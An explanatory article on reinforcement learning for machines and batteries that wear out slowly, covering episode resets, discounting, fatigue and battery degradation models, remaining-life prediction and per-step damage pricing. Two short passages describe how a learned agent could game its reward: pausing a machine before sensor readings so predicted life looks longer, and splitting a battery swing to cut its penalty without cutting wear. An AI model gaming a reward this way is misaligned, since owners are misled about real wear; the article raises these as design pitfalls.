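# Rewarding learned agents for slow damage that no single episode shows

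## Why an episode's score can miss the damage

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and training makes it favour actions that earn higher scores. Engineers use this method to control robots, batteries and engines, and AI companies use it to train language models to write code. Most of this training happens in short runs, each scored separately and followed by a fresh start. This works well for tasks that end with the run but poorly for harm that builds up across thousands of runs, because such harm may not change any single run's score.

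The *agent* is the system that acts, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, takes an action and gets back a *reward*, which is a single number. Its *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions, and training adjusts that rule. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes the environment's *state*, which includes everything that bears on what happens next, from the observation, which is only what the environment exposes to the agent and can leave out important parts of the state. This distinction matters for damage because a crack inside a steel arm is part of the state but is part of the observation only if the sensors detect it.

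An *episode* is one bounded run of a task, at the end of which the agent gets its score. Then comes a *reset*, which returns the environment to a fresh starting state. The *return* is the sum of rewards that training tries to maximise, usually over one episode. Most algorithms don't add the rewards up at face value. They apply a *discount factor*, written $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future:

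$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, while with $\gamma = 1$ a reward at the end of the run counts as much as the next one.

Four kinds of slow harm fit this setting. In metal fatigue, repeated loads grow cracks in a part until it breaks, though no single load would have broken it. In battery ageing, each charge and discharge cycle slightly reduces the battery's capacity. In resource depletion, a fishery can give full catches for years while the stock shrinks. In software decay, a program can pass all its tests after every change and still get harder to change. In each case, one can at least try to define a *damage state*, a number from 0 (new) to 1 (failed or exhausted) that measures how much of the system's life or stock is gone.

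### Three ways damage stays out of the score

An episode's score misses damage most directly when the reset between episodes repairs it. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that a reset can refill resources, undo changes to the environment, or rescue an agent from a bad position. Each of these breaks the link between an earlier action and its later consequence. If the agent isn't told about the reset, a regular world can look irregular to it, as when an exhausted resource reappears. In a simulator that starts every episode with a new gearbox, no gearbox is used long enough to wear out, so the agent can't learn about that harm there, however long it trains.

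What matters here is the restoring and not the word "episode". As Meinert and colleagues note, engineers can log one uninterrupted run as several segments without any effect on learning, so long as the divisions neither inform the learner nor put anything back. (Some researchers remove resets on purpose, for exactly this reason.)

On real hardware the damage usually does persist, because the battery isn't replaced after each training run, but the consequences come after the episode has ended. Jeong, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Active management of battery degradation in wireless sensor network*, simulated solar-powered sensors on a pair of bridges in South Korea. They trained an agent on 30-day episodes to decide which sensors should be awake, then tested it over a continuous year. The average battery used up about 2.9% of its cycle life that year, or roughly 0.24% per episode. At that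 rate, and ignoring other causes of ageing such as heat, a battery lasts for some 400 episodes. The researchers were worried about the expense of travelling to a remote site to replace the batteries, which no 30-day score includes, so they had to add a term for battery wear to the reward. The term penalises uneven wear across the network, so that one trip can replace all the batteries.

A run can also be too short to include one complete unit of wear. Battery models measure wear by counting charge cycles, which take time to complete, so the experiments in *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) all run over long horizons.

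Finally, sensors may not detect the damage until it is advanced, if they detect it at all. Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, trained a robot arm to push a two-kilogram object with a tool. The policy received four numbers, all relative positions. No sensor measures how much life a tool has left, so the researchers had to estimate it from a stress simulation after each episode. When they rewarded only the pushing, the arm often used whichever part of the tool made pushing easy, and that part was often structurally weak.

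A warning that comes too late may not help an agent. Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, simulated the career of a bricklayer whose damage state follows a model of the human knee. The agent could not observe the damage and instead got a warning signal that carried information only once damage passed 0.3. The trained agent's careers ended before that point, at a damage of 0.16, because it had stopped doing enough of the trade's core work to keep the job. Blanking out the signal made no detectable difference to how long the careers lasted.

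A training set-up can easily have all three of these problems at once, and each needs a separate fix. Removing the reset does not help if scoring still ends before the part breaks. Scoring a whole working life includes the breakage in the return, but it does not let the agent observe how worn the part is on a given day. Even a perfect wear sensor changes nothing if wear never reduces the agent's reward.

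### A machine run fast or gently

Suppose an agent can run a machine fast or gently. Running it fast earns 10 per episode and uses up 0.002 of the machine's life. Running it gently earns 9 per episode and uses up 0.0005. A new machine costs 1,000.

| | Fast | Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Earned per episode | 10 | 9 |
| Life used per episode | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Episodes until the machine fails | 500 | 2,000 |
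| Earned over the machine's life | 5,000 | 18,000 |
| Left after buying a new machine | 4,000 | 17,000 |
| Net earnings per episode | 8 | 8.5 |

The fast policy scores higher in every episode, earning 10 to the gentle policy's 9. Over a machine's whole life, after subtracting 1,000 for each replacement machine, the fast policy earns (5,000 − 1,000)/500 = 8 per episode and the gentle policy earns (18,000 − 1,000)/2,000 = 8.5. Over 2,000 episodes, the fast policy uses up four machines and nets 16,000, while the gentle policy uses up one and nets 17,000.

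The ranking depends on what a machine costs. If a new one costs $C$, an episode of fast running nets $10 - 0.002C$ and an episode of gentle running nets $9 - 0.0005C$. The two are equal when $C$ is about 667. Below that figure it is right to run the machine fast and wear it out. So damage is not something an agent should avoid at any price, and a policy that wears out cheap parts may be a good one. What is wrong with the per-episode score is that it ranks fast above gentle whether a new machine costs 100 or 100,000. (One remedy is to deduct a *damage price*, a charge for each unit of damage an action causes.)

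This example shows all three problems. If a reset restores the machine after every episode, fast running earns 10 every episode for ever, but only in the simulator. If the wear persists but each episode is scored separately, 499 episodes in 500 show no loss, and the last one takes the whole loss of 1,000 although its own actions caused only 0.002 of the damage. And if the only gauge, like the bricklayer's warning signal, doesn't move until the damage reaches 0.3, the fast policy runs for 150 episodes before there is any sign of wear.

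### Longer episodes and the discount factor

Making the episode as long as the machine's life would include the breakage, but it may not help because of the discount factor.

Suppose each of the old episodes took 20 steps, which is the length Wu and colleagues used for their pushing task. Then 500 of them, joined end to end, make a run of 10,000 steps with the cost of a new machine at the end. A discount factor of 0.99 is a common choice. It gives a loss 10,000 steps away a weight of

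$$0.99^{10{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-44}.$$

At the start of the run, the 1,000 for a new machine counts for about $2 \times 10^{-41}$. The return includes this loss, but the loss has practically no effect on it. Much shorter delays also cause this problem. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* that, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is a thousand steps away counts for only about 0.00004.

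As a rule of thumb, the effective horizon, the number of future steps that carry significant weight, is about $1/(1-\gamma)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, so a controller that acts ten times a second plans about ten seconds ahead. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) fixes the physical time window first and derives the discount factor from it, so that acting more often does not shorten the window.

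If earnings arrive evenly over the 20 steps and a new machine replaces each broken one at once, gentle running has the higher return only when the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.99988. This gives an effective horizon of about 8,000 steps, not far short of the life of a machine run fast.

Raising the discount factor can make an agent's choices worse if it isn't raised far enough. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example where one branch of a fork has rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The discounted value of that branch is $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which is zero at $\gamma = 0$, rises to 12.5 at $\gamma = 0.5$, and falls back to zero at $\gamma = 1$. The best policy avoids the branch when the discount factor is very low or very high, and takes it in between, where the gain has a moderate weight and the later loss has a smaller one. Slow damage usually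 follows the same pattern of an early gain and a later loss.

### The wrong horizon, or the right one badly learned

Setting the discount factor to 1 sometimes gives the correct objective, but long horizons make that objective hard to learn. An agent may overwork its machine because it has the wrong horizon or because it has failed to learn what the right one requires, and both faults occur.

Li and colleagues trained simulated robots on three tasks, such as visiting fifteen zones as quickly as possible, with up to 2,000 steps per run. The true goal was the undiscounted total reward. They used a standard algorithm, PPO, with discount factors of 0.99, 0.9975 and 1, the last of which matches the true goal. Lower discount factors gave better final results on all three tasks, even though the researchers graded every agent on the undiscounted total. They attribute this to noise, which makes it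 harder for an agent to tell good actions from bad. When they ran one fixed policy repeatedly from the same starting point, the undiscounted totals varied far more than the discounted ones, and the variation grew with the length of the run.

They then changed the algorithm to estimate the spread of the return as well as its average, and to make more cautious updates where the spread was large. With that change, undiscounted training matched or beat discounted PPO on every task. It did clearly better on a version in which each zone had its own deadline, so the agent had to plan its route around what would expire later.

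They also have evidence for the last fault, the wrong horizon. On the task with deadlines, a stronger agent with a hand-designed breakdown of the problem scored higher than ordinary discounted PPO on the undiscounted total but lower on the discounted total. So the PPO agent had learned to do rather well at the objective it was given, but that objective was not the intended one.

Other work points to the same dilemma. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), in which an agent tunes an optimisation algorithm's settings as it runs, links a drop in performance to episodes that outlast the effective horizon. It conjectures that a higher discount factor would help, most of all on large problems. But *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that, in methods that learn from stored experience, raising the discount factor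 tends to make errors accumulate in long-run value estimates and make it harder to work out how much any single action contributed.

Scoring both policies on the training objective shows which fault the agent has. Watching it does not, because it runs the machine too fast in either case. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the 20-step episodes above, fast running has a return of about 50 and gentle running about 45, so an agent that runs the machine fast has correctly optimized the wrong objective, and more training will only reinforce that policy. If the objective is net earnings over whole lives, gentle running scores higher, and an agent that still runs the machine fast has failed to learn. The bricklayer seems to be mostly a case of failed learning. Maass and Janzen trained that agent on the undiscounted return of a career that could last until age 65, but its careers ended at age 27.8 on average.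 The case is not clear-cut, because the agent also could not observe the work history that decided whether it kept the job.

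## Turning a history of use into a damage number

Penalizing an agent for damage requires knowing how much damage it did. For metal parts, engineers have a standard way to calculate this from a record of the loads. They find the stress at each point of the part, split the stress history into cycles, look up how many cycles of each size the material survives, and add up the fractions of life used. Battery researchers have borrowed most of this method.

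### From loads to a damage state

A single load puts different amounts of stress on different parts of a tool. A robot that pushes a box with the end of a tool may put little stress on the tip and a lot on a thin section of the handle. Wu and colleagues, who trained the tool-using robot arm, compute these stresses by finite element analysis. The software divides a digital model of the tool into small elements and calculates the stress in each one at every moment from the tool's shape, its material and the recorded forces.

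The resulting stress history is usually irregular, whereas a standard fatigue test repeats the same cycle until the specimen breaks. *Rainflow counting*, which Tatsuo Endo and M. Matsuishi developed in 1968, splits an irregular history into cycles that match those in the tests. The analyst first discards everything except the turning points, where the stress switches between rising and falling. For any four consecutive turning points A, B, C and D, if the swing from B to C lies inside the range from A to D, the analyst counts it as one full cycle, deletes B and C, and starts again. Whatever is left at the end counts as half cycles.

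For example, suppose the stress rises from 0 to 100 megapascals (MPa), falls to 60, rises to 80, and falls to 0. The swing from 60 to 80 lies inside the larger fall from 100 to 0, so it counts as a cycle of 20 MPa. Removing it leaves 0, 100, 0, which is one full cycle of 100 MPa. Counting each swing in order as a half cycle would instead give half cycles of 100, 40, 20 and 80 MPa, and would miss the full fall from 100 to 0. With the material constant used below, this would understate the damage by a third.

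The *stress-life curve* then gives the number of cycles $N$ that the material survives at a given stress range $\Delta\sigma$:

$$N = a\,(\Delta\sigma)^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from tests on the material. With $b = 5$, doubling the stress range divides the life by $2^5$, so each cycle does 32 times the damage. Cutting the stress range by just 10% makes the part last 1.7 times as long.

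Finally, *Miner's rule* adds up the damage. If the part goes through $n_i$ cycles of a size that would break it after $N_i$, those cycles use up the fraction $n_i/N_i$ of its life, and the damage state is

$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

The part should fail when $D$ reaches 1. (Many engineers call this the Palmgren–Miner rule, which *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* (2019) considers the more correct name.)

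Suppose an episode contains ten cycles of a size that would cause failure after 100,000, and one larger cycle of a size that would cause failure after 2,000. Its damage is

$$D = \frac{10}{100{,}000} + \frac{1}{2{,}000} = 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0006.$$

If every later episode is the same as the first, the *remaining useful life* after the first is $1/D - 1$, or about 1,670 episodes. The single large cycle causes 83% of the damage, although with $b = 5$ its stress range is only about 2.2 times that of each small cycle. An agent that eliminated all ten small cycles would extend the life to about 2,000 episodes, while one that kept them but cut the large cycle's stress range by 10% would extend it to about 2,530.

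Wu and colleagues calculate this sum for every element of the tool and take the shortest life as the life of the whole tool, because one broken element can be enough to break the tool. An agent therefore gains nothing by reducing the load on the stronger parts if it keeps loading the weakest one.

### Where simple addition goes wrong

Miner's rule is popular because it needs little data, but it is not very accurate. Huffman and Beckman (2012) note in *A non-linear damage accumulation fatigue model for predicting strain life* that parts in experiments fail when the sum is between 0.7 and 2.2. In the example above, this range would put the tool's life between about 1,170 and 3,670 episodes.

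The rule's error depends on the pattern of loads, which the agent controls, so the rule can rank two policies in the wrong order. A constant error would be easy to correct. If parts always failed at a damage number of 0.7, one could raise the penalty on damage to match, and the agent would learn the right policy.

Small cycles are one source of such errors. *Mean stress effect on Gaßner curves interpreted as shifted Wöhler curves* explains that the original rule leaves out cycles below the fatigue limit, the stress below which a material like steel should last indefinitely. Test engineers also often drop small cycles to save time. But some design handbooks count these cycles as damaging, especially in welded joints. An agent trained on a sum that omits them could vibrate a welded frame all day without penalty.

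The order of the loads also matters, but Miner's rule ignores it. Ray and Wu (1994) explain in *Fatigue damage control of mechanical systems* that, under identical stresses, a crack 100 micrometres long grows at a different rate from one 20 micrometres long, so the damage a load does depends on the damage already there. They write the actual damage as $D = \delta^{\gamma}$, where $\delta$ is the damage from Miner's rule. When $\gamma$ is greater than 1, damage builds up slowly at first and quickly near the end.

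That alone does not make the order of loads matter. If $\gamma$ were the same for all loads, $D$ would depend only on the total $\delta$, which is the same in any order. Ray and Wu show that $\gamma$ therefore has to differ between loads. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2 for a heavy load and 4 for a light one, and the part spends half its rated life under one load, then runs under the other until it breaks.

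| | Heavy load first | Light load first |
|---|---|---|
| Damage at the switch | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 |
| Share of life this damage represents under the new load | 71% | 25% |
| Share of life left under the new load | 29% | 75% |
| Miner's sum at failure | 0.79 | 1.25 |

Under Miner's rule, the part would have 50% of its life left in both cases. These values of $\gamma$ are made up, but both sums fall within the range that Huffman and Beckman give.

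Huffman and Beckman's own model has the same general shape, with crack growth that accelerates as damage builds up. An overload early in a part's life shortens that life more than the same overload later, because the stretch of the curve it skips would have taken more ordinary cycles to get through. The model's predictions agreed well with published tests on two steels and an aluminium alloy.

Applying heavy loads before light ones does not always do more damage. *Progressive Damage Modelling and Fatigue Life Prediction of Plain-weave Composite Laminates* (2021) reports that light loads followed by heavy ones did more damage in woven composite sheets that had already suffered an impact. So no single rule, such as "save the hard work for later", can be built into the reward for every material.

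### Damage-mitigating control in the 1990s

Ray and Wu wanted a better damage model so that they could use it to control machines. One of their examples was the main engine of the Space Shuttle. Its designers intended it to fly 55 times before any major maintenance, but in practice crews took it apart after every flight. *Damage-mitigating control of power systems for structural durability and high performance* (1995) describes the key idea of damage-mitigating control as accepting a small loss of performance for a significant gain in service life. This is plausible because damage rises steeply with stress on the stress-life curve, so running an engine slightly less aggressively could make it last much longer.

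Counting cycles was awkward for this purpose, because a controller acts many times within a single cycle. Ray and Wu instead wrote damage as a differential equation in time:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = h(v, q)$$

Here $v$ is the damage so far and $q$ is the current load, such as the stress and temperature at a critical point. The equation gives the damage done between any two moments, even if the cycle has not closed. It has the same form as the equations for the engine, so a planner can work with both together. In reinforcement learning terms, damage becomes part of the state. Their planner penalized damage, set upper limits on the damage rate and the total damage, and looked for the best sequence of controls within those limits.

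Five years later, *Damage Mitigating Controller Design for Structural Durability* (Patankar and Ray, 1999) reported a serious problem with earlier controllers of this kind. Patankar and Ray simulated a reusable rocket engine whose chamber pressure had to rise from 14.5 to 20.7 MPa in a third of a second, and compared four controllers. One aimed only at performance, and the other three gave increasing weight to protecting the turbine blades. Under the damage model that the designers had used, each step towards protection reduced the damage to the blades. This trend disappeared when the same controllers were run with a model of crack growth that accounts for varying loads.

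An overload can slow a crack's growth. A crack grows only while its faces are apart, and they separate only above the crack opening stress. A high peak raises this threshold, which then takes time to fall. In the simulation, crack growth slowed for about 0.2 seconds after the peak. The performance controller produced the highest peak, so it also slowed the crack the most. The older model left out this effect and exaggerated the damage done by the performance controller.

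An overload extends the crack immediately and then slows its growth for a while. Whether it shortens or lengthens the part's life overall depends on the material and on what follows, so this need not contradict Huffman and Beckman's model, in which an early overload shortens life. Huffman and Beckman also warn that extreme loads may need a model of what happens at the crack's tip.

Patankar and Ray's result shows that a controller can look protective only because of the model used to design it. They simulated only one manoeuvre, so the result doesn't show that protecting the blades is useless. They conclude that crack length alone is not enough to describe the damage, and that a controller also needs the crack opening stress. A learned agent seems even more likely than a designed controller to be misled by errors in the damage model, since training will find whatever behaviour lowers the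 modelled damage, including behaviour that lowers it only because the model is wrong.

### The battery version

Battery researchers treat ageing as a kind of fatigue. In place of stress they use the state of charge (how full the battery is), and rainflow counting splits its history into cycles of different depths. A cycle from 80% charge down to 30% and back has a depth $d$ of 0.5. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Cycle-based Degradation Model for Battery Energy Storage Planning and Operation*, list several formulas for the damage done by one cycle. The exponential one is

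$$\Phi(d) = k\,d\,e^{cd}$$

with constants $k$ and $c$ that depend on the type of battery. The factor $d$ reflects the amount of charge that passes through the battery, and the exponential is an extra penalty for depth. The penalty can be large. Shi and colleagues give the example of a common lithium-ion type that degrades ten times as much near full depth as at 10% depth, for the same amount of charging. To match that, $c$ has to be about 2.6, and then one full cycle does 3.6 times the damage of two half-depth cycles.

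Other researchers use a power law, as in the stress-life curve. *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation* (Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2026) uses $\Phi(d) = 0.000524\,d^{2.03}$ for the same type of battery and multiplies the result by the replacement cost, so a total of 1 stands for a whole battery. Under this formula, the battery would last about 1,900 full cycles. For the same amount of charging, full cycles do 10.7 times the damage of cycles at 10% depth, very close to Shi and colleagues' figure. But one full cycle does only about twice the damage of two half-depth cycles, compared with 3.6 times under the exponential formula. So two formulas can nearly agree on how full cycles compare with 10% cycles and still give an agent quite different incentives to choose half-depth cycles over full ones.

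A small change in the formula can reverse the advice. Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, write the cost of a cycle as $\alpha e^{\beta d}$, without the factor $d$, and set $\beta$ to 1.3. One full cycle then has a slightly lower cost than two half-depth ones (3.67 against 3.83, in units of $\alpha$), and they conclude that a single deep cycle is typically preferable to several shallower ones. Their formula also gives a cycle of practically no depth a cost of $\alpha$. With the factor $d$ restored and the same $\beta$, the full cycle is nearly twice as damaging as the two half-depth cycles. Shi and colleagues' form is the better choice here because it agrees with their evidence that deep cycles do more damage for the same charge.

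Kwon and Zhu list temperature, fast charging and average state of charge as other causes of battery aging, though they consider cycle depth the most relevant in daily operation. A cycle's depth is unknown until the battery switches between charging and discharging, so *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* instead bases each battery's penalty on how far its state of charge is from where it was at the last switch.

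### Predicting remaining life from sensors

These calculations all need a record of the loads and a model of how the material responds. A gearbox or jet engine may have no good model, but there may be years of sensor data. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Model-based Prognostics* (2026) defines *prognostics* as predicting a running machine's remaining useful life from current and past monitoring data. Physical models can do this too, but much recent work uses machine learning.

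*Local-Global Feature Mixer and Trend-Guided Consistent Learning for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) distinguishes two common ways to turn a history of use into a damage number with machine learning. In direct mapping, a model predicts remaining life straight from sensor readings. Other methods first build a *health indicator*, a single number that tracks the machine's condition, and extrapolate it to the point of failure. Direct mapping does not need a model of how the machine degrades, but it does need enough representative records of machines that ran until they failed.

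Records that follow a machine until it fails are scarce, because owners usually replace expensive machines before then. Researchers therefore rely heavily on C-MAPSS, a set of simulated jet-engine histories that end in failure. Deep neural networks do well on it, according to *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* (2026). But *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) notes that such simulations often miss the full complexity of real operation, and that real operating data make up only about 24% of the data in recent work. So high scores on C-MAPSS are weak evidence of how well a method would work on real machines.

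A recent survey describes similar gaps. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025) reports that industrial data are often noisy or incomplete, and may include no examples of worn or faulty machines. A network trained on so little data can make physically impossible predictions, for example about how wear progresses. One remedy is to penalise the network during training when it violates a known equation or predicts that irreversible damage has shrunk. This reduces the need for data, but Fink and colleagues warn that simple constraints can leave out complicated physics, and that solving the full equations takes a lot of computing.

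*Recent advances in data-driven methods for degradation modelling across applications* (Jarosz, Zagorowska and Baranowski, 2025) covers engineering, materials science and medicine. Jarosz and colleagues rate deep learning highly for its predictions, but it needs large datasets and its results are hard to interpret. Markov models, which treat wear as a series of jumps between a few conditions, do well in the short term but less well in the long term. They also call for standard benchmark datasets and accuracy measures, and for better ways to handle missing data and express uncertainty.

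Two of these weaknesses matter more when an agent learns from the predictions. First, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Model-based Prognostics* notes that data-driven methods often struggle outside the conditions in their training data. An agent that tries to make a machine last longer will tend to create such conditions, because it will run the machine in new ways. Second, *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* notes that sensor-based methods typically do not separate accumulated wear from the machine's current condition. A bearing that cools down during a pause may look healthier without being any less worn. If the reward rises with predicted life, an agent could learn to pause the machine before each reading.

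### Scoring the predictions

The simplest way to score a prediction is to measure how far it was from the actual life. But errors in the two directions have different consequences. If the prediction is too short, the owner throws away a working part, and if it is too long, the part breaks in use. Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, therefore score a method by the maintenance decisions it leads to. They take the average cost of maintenance over a part's life, divide it by the average length of that life, and call the result $R$. The score is

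$$M = \frac{R - R_{\text{perfect}}}{R_{\text{perfect}}}$$

where $R_{\text{perfect}}$ is the cost with perfect knowledge of when each part will fail. A score of 0 is the best possible.

The machine that lasts for 500 episodes when run fast costs 1,000 to replace. With perfect prediction, the owner replaces it just before it fails, at a cost of 2 per episode. A cautious method that always replaces it after 400 episodes costs 2.50 per episode and scores 0.25. Another method might keep machines for 490 episodes on average but let one in five break, with each breakdown costing 3,000. Its average cost is then 1,400 per machine, or 2.86 per episode, and it scores 0.43. This second method is worse to use, even though it gets much closer to the machine's true life on average.

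The score depends on the rule for replacing parts as well as on the predictions, so it can't measure how good a method is for every purpose. A method could get every replacement date right and still not help distinguish between two ways of running the machine. An agent that uses predictions to decide how hard to run a machine would need a different test that measures how long machines last under that agent.

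### Why early predictions are the least certain

Predictions are usually worst when a machine is nearly new, partly because there is so little damage to measure. Suppose damage follows Ray and Wu's curve with $\gamma = 4$, and a sensor measures it to within 0.02. After 20% of the machine's life, the damage is only 0.0016, and the sensor can only place the machine somewhere between new and 38% of the way through its life. After 90%, the damage is 0.66, and the same sensor narrows the range to between 89% and 91%. On this curve, a gauge that starts to move only when damage reaches 0.3, like the bricklayer's warning signal, would show nothing for the first 74% of the machine's life.

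Researchers often leave early wear out of their training labels. For C-MAPSS, *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026) uses piecewise-linear labels, which hold the remaining life at a fixed ceiling while an engine is young and then count down to failure. The network is therefore not trained to predict differences that the sensors don't show. But a new engine and a young one that has already used up some of its life get the same label, so an agent rewarded on such predictions would get no extra reward for treating a young engine gently.

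The other reason is that more of the future is unknown. A prediction for a new machine has to cover every load it will meet, including accidents. Ray and Wu propose monitoring damage during operation and revising the estimate of remaining life, which works because less of the future has to be predicted at each revision. But for an agent deciding how hard to run the machine, the early estimates matter most, because most of the machine's life can still be saved then.

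## Charging the agent for damage at each step

Once engineers can put a number on the damage an episode does, they can deduct its cost from the reward. Suppose a policy earns $r$ per episode and uses up a fraction $d$ of a machine's life, and a new machine costs $C$. The machine lasts for $1/d$ episodes, so after paying for its replacement the policy nets

$$\frac{r/d - C}{1/d} = r - Cd$$

per episode. The left side covers a whole working life, but the right side needs only the record of one episode and the price of a machine. In the earlier example, with a machine that costs 1,000, fast running gets 10 − 2 = 8 and gentle running gets 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. These are the figures that the lifetime totals gave. The damage price is therefore just the cost of a replacement, and deducting $Cd$ inside the episode makes gentle running score higher, as it should.

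The deduction works even if the simulator installs a new gearbox after every episode, because $d$ depends on the loads during the episode, not on the gearbox's state afterwards. If the trainer splits the charge over the steps that cause the damage, the discount factor hardly reduces it. The agent doesn't need to sense how worn the machine is, since the charge for each unit of life used is the same on a new machine as on an old one.

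### When a single price is wrong

That last advantage depends on damage adding up linearly, which it doesn't in Ray and Wu's model. With the earlier exponents of 2 for the heavy load and 4 for the light one, two stretches of use, one under each load, can do different amounts of damage even if each would take up a thousandth of a new part's life. When the damage state is 0.0016, the stretch under the light load does 0.4 times as much damage as the one under the heavy load. Just before failure, it does twice as much. Miner's rule gives both stretches the same charge at every damage state. A correct charge would have to change with the damage state, and the agent would need to know that state to respond to it.

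A curved damage measure works if all loads follow the same curve and the agent is charged for the share of life used. Charging for the raw measurement, such as the length of a crack, makes early wear count for too little. With an exponent of 4, the first half of a part's life would attract only 6% of the total charge, and an agent trained on young parts would act as if wear carried almost no penalty.

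An uncertain replacement cost is less serious, because net earnings are linear in $C$, so the trainer needs only the average cost. The estimate of that average must still fall on the right side of the point where the best choice changes, which is 667 in the example. If the trainer sets the price at 600 and a machine really costs 1,000, fast running scores 8.8 and gentle running 8.7. The agent therefore runs the machine fast and earns 0.5 less per episode than it would by running it gently. Any price from 667 up would have avoided this loss. If the agent can choose any speed, each error in the price shifts its choice a little.

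Some components, such as a satellite's battery, can't be replaced, so they have no replacement cost. Wearing one out costs the owner everything it could still have earned. In the example, the machine would earn 5,000 before failing for good if run fast and 18,000 if run gently, so the right price for its whole life is 18,000. At that price, gentle running breaks even and fast running scores −26 per episode. At 20,000, even gentle running scores −1, and an agent that could leave the machine switched off would do so. The trainer therefore has to know how much the best policy can earn before setting the price meant to produce that policy. The right price also depends on how long the machine is needed. If the mission ends after 400 episodes, the machine survives either way, so the right price is zero.

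Operators of grid batteries face a version of this problem. *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging* (2024) explains that counting depreciation as a cost can raise overall profit by making the battery last longer, but that depreciation is only a proxy for the future revenue lost to ageing. Operators use this proxy because simulating the battery's whole life takes too much computation and requires decades of future price data, which nobody has.

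### Pricing a cycle before it closes

Battery wear is hard to penalize step by step, even when the size of the penalty is right. Rainflow counting can't assign damage to a cycle until the cycle closes, so the most faithful penalty would be zero at almost every step and large whenever a cycle closed. By then, the actions that made the cycle deep may be hundreds of steps in the past, which makes learning slow and unstable.

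In *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues train an agent to control several batteries that help keep a power grid's frequency steady by absorbing or supplying energy on request. The fleet must meet each request as fully as it physically can, and the agent decides only how to divide the work. Its reward includes only battery wear, with no earnings to weigh against it.

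For each battery, the researchers track the *switching point*, the most recent peak or trough in its state of charge. Let $x$ be the distance from that point before an action and $x'$ the distance after it. The reward for the step is

$$-\left(\alpha e^{\beta x'} - \alpha e^{\beta x}\right),$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the battery. Moving further from the switching point costs something at once, and the same movement costs more the further the battery has already gone. With $\beta = 1.3$, the value that Kwon and Zhu use, going from 40% to 50% away from the switching point costs 1.7 times as much as the first 10%.

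These charges telescope. Over a swing that starts at the switching point and ends at depth $d$, each step adds a term that the next step subtracts, and what remains is

$$\alpha e^{\beta d} - \alpha.$$

This is the cost of a half-cycle of depth $d$, minus the constant $\alpha$ that made one full-depth cycle appear to cost less than two half-depth ones. With that constant subtracted and $\beta$ still 1.3, a full-depth swing costs $2.67\alpha$ and two half-depth swings cost $1.83\alpha$.

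Small cycles inside large ones make the switching point harder to track. Suppose a battery charges from 20% to 60%, drops to 50%, and then charges to 80%. At the start of the second rise, the switching point is 50%. When the charge passes 60% again, the small cycle between 50% and 60% is complete, and rainflow counting removes it. This leaves a single rise that began at 20%, so the switching point returns to 20%. To track these changes, Srinivasa and colleagues keep a running list of peaks and troughs and delete a pair whenever a cycle closes.

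Without the jump, the agent's penalty for this sequence would be 11% too low. Worse, the agent could learn to avoid part of the penalty. If it had to raise the battery's charge by 60 points, it could pause halfway, discharge slightly and then continue, which would cut the penalty for the rise by 19% with practically the same wear.

Discounting makes the sum inexact in any case. The fleet agent's discount factor is below 1, so discounting shrinks the penalties for the later parts of a swing the most, and those penalties are the largest. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a swing of half the battery's capacity, the agent counts about 95% of the total penalty if the swing takes 10 steps, but only about 60% if it takes 100. A slow deep cycle therefore incurs a smaller discounted penalty than a fast one of the same depth.

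### Results for the battery fleet

Srinivasa and colleagues first tested the agent on an artificial signal with four possible requests, using two batteries of various sizes over 100,000 steps. They compared it with a naive policy, which divides each request in proportion to the batteries' capacities, and a greedy policy, which picks the action with the best immediate reward and doesn't look ahead. After each run they applied full rainflow counting to measure the damage. Five of the nine pairs of battery sizes show the pattern (rewards closer to zero are better, and damage is the total for both batteries):

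| Battery sizes | Reward: naive | Reward: greedy | Reward: learned | Damage: naive | Damage: greedy | Damage: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | −14.17 | −3.89 | −1.66 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 3 and 5 | −41.64 | −28.41 | −24.57 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 10 and 10 | −50.46 | −47.27 | −44.88 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 20 and 20 | −29.77 | −27.28 | −26.01 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 50 and 50 | −12.23 | −11.34 | −9.90 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

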